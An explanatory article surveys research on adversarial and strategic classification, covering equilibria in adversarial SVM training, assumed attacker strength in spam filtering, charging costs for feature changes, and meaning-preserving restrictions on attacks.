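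The game still has a stable solution. Suppose the attacker moves each weak feature by only 0.04, so that its mean is zero in both classes. The SVM then gives these features no weight, so the attacker gains nothing by moving them further. Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which gives no weight to any non-robust feature. The alternating procedure does not reach an equilibrium because the attacker always uses the full budget.

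For linear classifiers, the repair is to put the formula for the worst change into the objective before minimising it, as Tsipras and colleagues did. Training then accounts for how the attack changes with the weights. In an experiment with 10,000 artificial training examples, this method gave fairly stable weights, while alternating training gave fluctuating weights with perfect standard accuracy and no robust accuracy.

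The proof assumes that the designer refits the classifier completely after every attack, while network training usually makes one small adjustment, so it does not show that adversarial training fails for neural networks. In Li and Li's analysis, which uses small adjustments, the weight on the non-robust feature stops growing instead of changing sign. But Balcan and colleagues also used gradient steps in their experiment, and training still fluctuated, so small steps do not always prevent the problem.

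### Assuming too strong an attacker

For images, it is convenient in theory to assume that the attacker can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. For spam and fraud, the designer has to guess which changes are practical for the attacker. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) compares two such guesses. In both, the attacker changes only malicious examples, and the SVM minimises the hinge loss after the worst permitted change.

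A free-range attacker can move each feature a set fraction of the way to its highest or lowest possible value. A restrained attacker can only move each feature towards a target, such as the average legitimate message. The largest permitted fraction of the distance from the present value x to the target value t is

C_ξ × (1 − C_δ|t − x| / (|x| + |t|))

where the designer chooses both constants between 0 and 1. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, a feature at 1 with a target of 3 may move 75 per cent of the way, to 2.5. If the target is 9, it may move only 60 per cent of the way. The formula reflects the idea that a scam message loses its value to the sender as it becomes more like ordinary mail.

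The table shows accuracy on 350,000 web pages, some of them spam. The simulated attack moved every spam page partway towards a randomly chosen legitimate page, so the attack matched neither guess exactly.

| Attacker assumed in training | No attack | Moved 50% | Moved 70% | Moved 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SVM) | 87.4% | 64.4% | 53.4% | 42.7% |
| Free-range, fraction 0.1 | 81.4% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 46.3% |
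| Free-range, fraction 0.9 | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5, C_δ = 1 | 85.5% | 77.2% | 64.1% | 45.4% |

A classifier trained against a very strong free-range attacker was equally accurate whatever the attack, probably because it called every page spam. Training against the restrained attacker lowered accuracy by about 2 points without an attack and raised it by about 13 when spam pages moved halfway. It left accuracy without an attack unchanged only at the mildest settings, although Zhou and colleagues say that it loses nothing in that case. With C_ξ = 0.9, accuracy without an attack fell to 82.2 per cent.

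Mistakes did less harm on a collection of 4,601 emails in which the two classes were easier to separate. When there was no attack, even the strongest free-range assumption lowered accuracy only from 88.1 to 82.4 per cent. Zhou and colleagues advise starting from attacks that experts consider plausible and increasing the assumed strength until accuracy begins to fall. A designer can also set different constants for different features, to reflect that some features are much harder to change than others.

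### Charging for each change

Some people who try to influence a classifier are not enemies of its designer. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict how well a child will do. If parents learn of this, they can fill an attic with unread books.

In their model, the designer publishes a classifier, and each person then decides whether to change their features. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person who would otherwise be rejected will spend anything less than 2 on changes that get them accepted. The designer wants the decision to match the true label the person had before any change.

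Suppose the children who will do well are those from households with more than 150 books, and each extra book costs 0.02. A family can then add just under 100 books before the expense outweighs the benefit. If the school requires 250 books, every family that started with more than 150 can reach the threshold, and no other family will try. The decisions are all correct, but many of the successful families had to buy useless books, and that expense is not part of the designer's objective.

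The result depends on the assumed price being correct. If books really cost 0.01, families that started with more than 50 books can reach 250, and the school admits children it meant to reject. If they cost 0.04, only families that started with more than 200 can reach 250, and the school rejects children it wanted.

With several features, Hardt and colleagues can solve the problem efficiently when the cost of a change is the score of the new features minus the score of the old ones, or zero if that is negative. People can move between inputs with the same score at no cost, so the designer gains nothing by distinguishing among those inputs, and the best classifier only needs a threshold on the score. The score gives more weight to features that cost more to change, so this is a milder form of the rule that a classifier should rely on conserved features. For arbitrary costs, even closely approximating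 the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

They tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The simulation penalized spammers heavily for omitting a web address, because the message would lose its purpose, and lightly for adding words. The researchers then made the true penalties differ from those the classifier assumed, in both the relative weights of the features and the form of the penalty function. Their classifier still beat a linear SVM when spammers made only modest changes. A hybrid that also assigned a high penalty to changing the SVM's score was often more accurate than either. However, the spammers were simulated, and the researchers describe the penalties they chose as rather arbitrary.

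### Keeping the message intact

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, limit how far the attacker can change a message's meaning, rather than penalizing changes. A language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and the attacker may alter those numbers only if their cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, stays above a threshold. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, they train against the one that harms the designer most.

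One example is a fraudulent message about a compromised account. A reworded version with the same meaning had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, while a string of random letters had a similarity of 0.735. The random letters evaded the classifier more easily, so an unrestricted attacker in the model would choose them, even though they could not deceive anyone. Training against such an attacker prepares the classifier for messages that no spammer would send.

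On emails and product reviews from years after the training data, classifiers trained with the restriction did better than an ordinary classifier and somewhat better than classifiers trained without the restriction. Their results also varied much less between 100 starting points. But the main comparison shows results for the best settings for each test year, which a designer would not know in advance. Among the thresholds of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the loosest consistently gave the worst typical performance.

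Benfield and colleagues used the strictest threshold, 0.999, when comparing starting points. But that threshold would rule out the reworded message in their own example, which is the kind of attack the model was supposed to allow. The benefit may therefore come partly from keeping the trained classifier close to the ordinary one, and not only from a more realistic attacker.

### When more options make the designer worse off

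Handina and Mazumdar (2024) prove in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* that having more classifiers to choose from can leave a designer worse off when other people respond to the choice, even though the old choices are still available.

In one of their examples, users object to a model's use of certain protected features. Some of them replace their data with random noise if the model uses those features, but report it honestly if it does not. Suppose there are two classes, and a model is right 95 per cent of the time with the protected features and 90 per cent without them. If a fifth of the data becomes noise, on which the model can only guess, accuracy with the protected features falls to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 per cent. The model is more accurate without those features whenever using them would turn more than about 11 per cent of the data into noise.

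Removing the protected features from the model makes the designer's promise to ignore them credible. The promise alone cannot bring the same benefit, because users know that if they reported honestly, a designer with access to those features would gain by using them.

The theorem applies only when both sides could do better than the equilibrium by changing their choices together. They can't when the attacker's gain is exactly the designer's loss, which is roughly true of spam filtering. The problem also doesn't arise when the designer commits to a classifier first and correctly predicts the attacker's response. A larger choice of features should therefore not harm a spam filter whose designer knows what spammers can change and trains for it.
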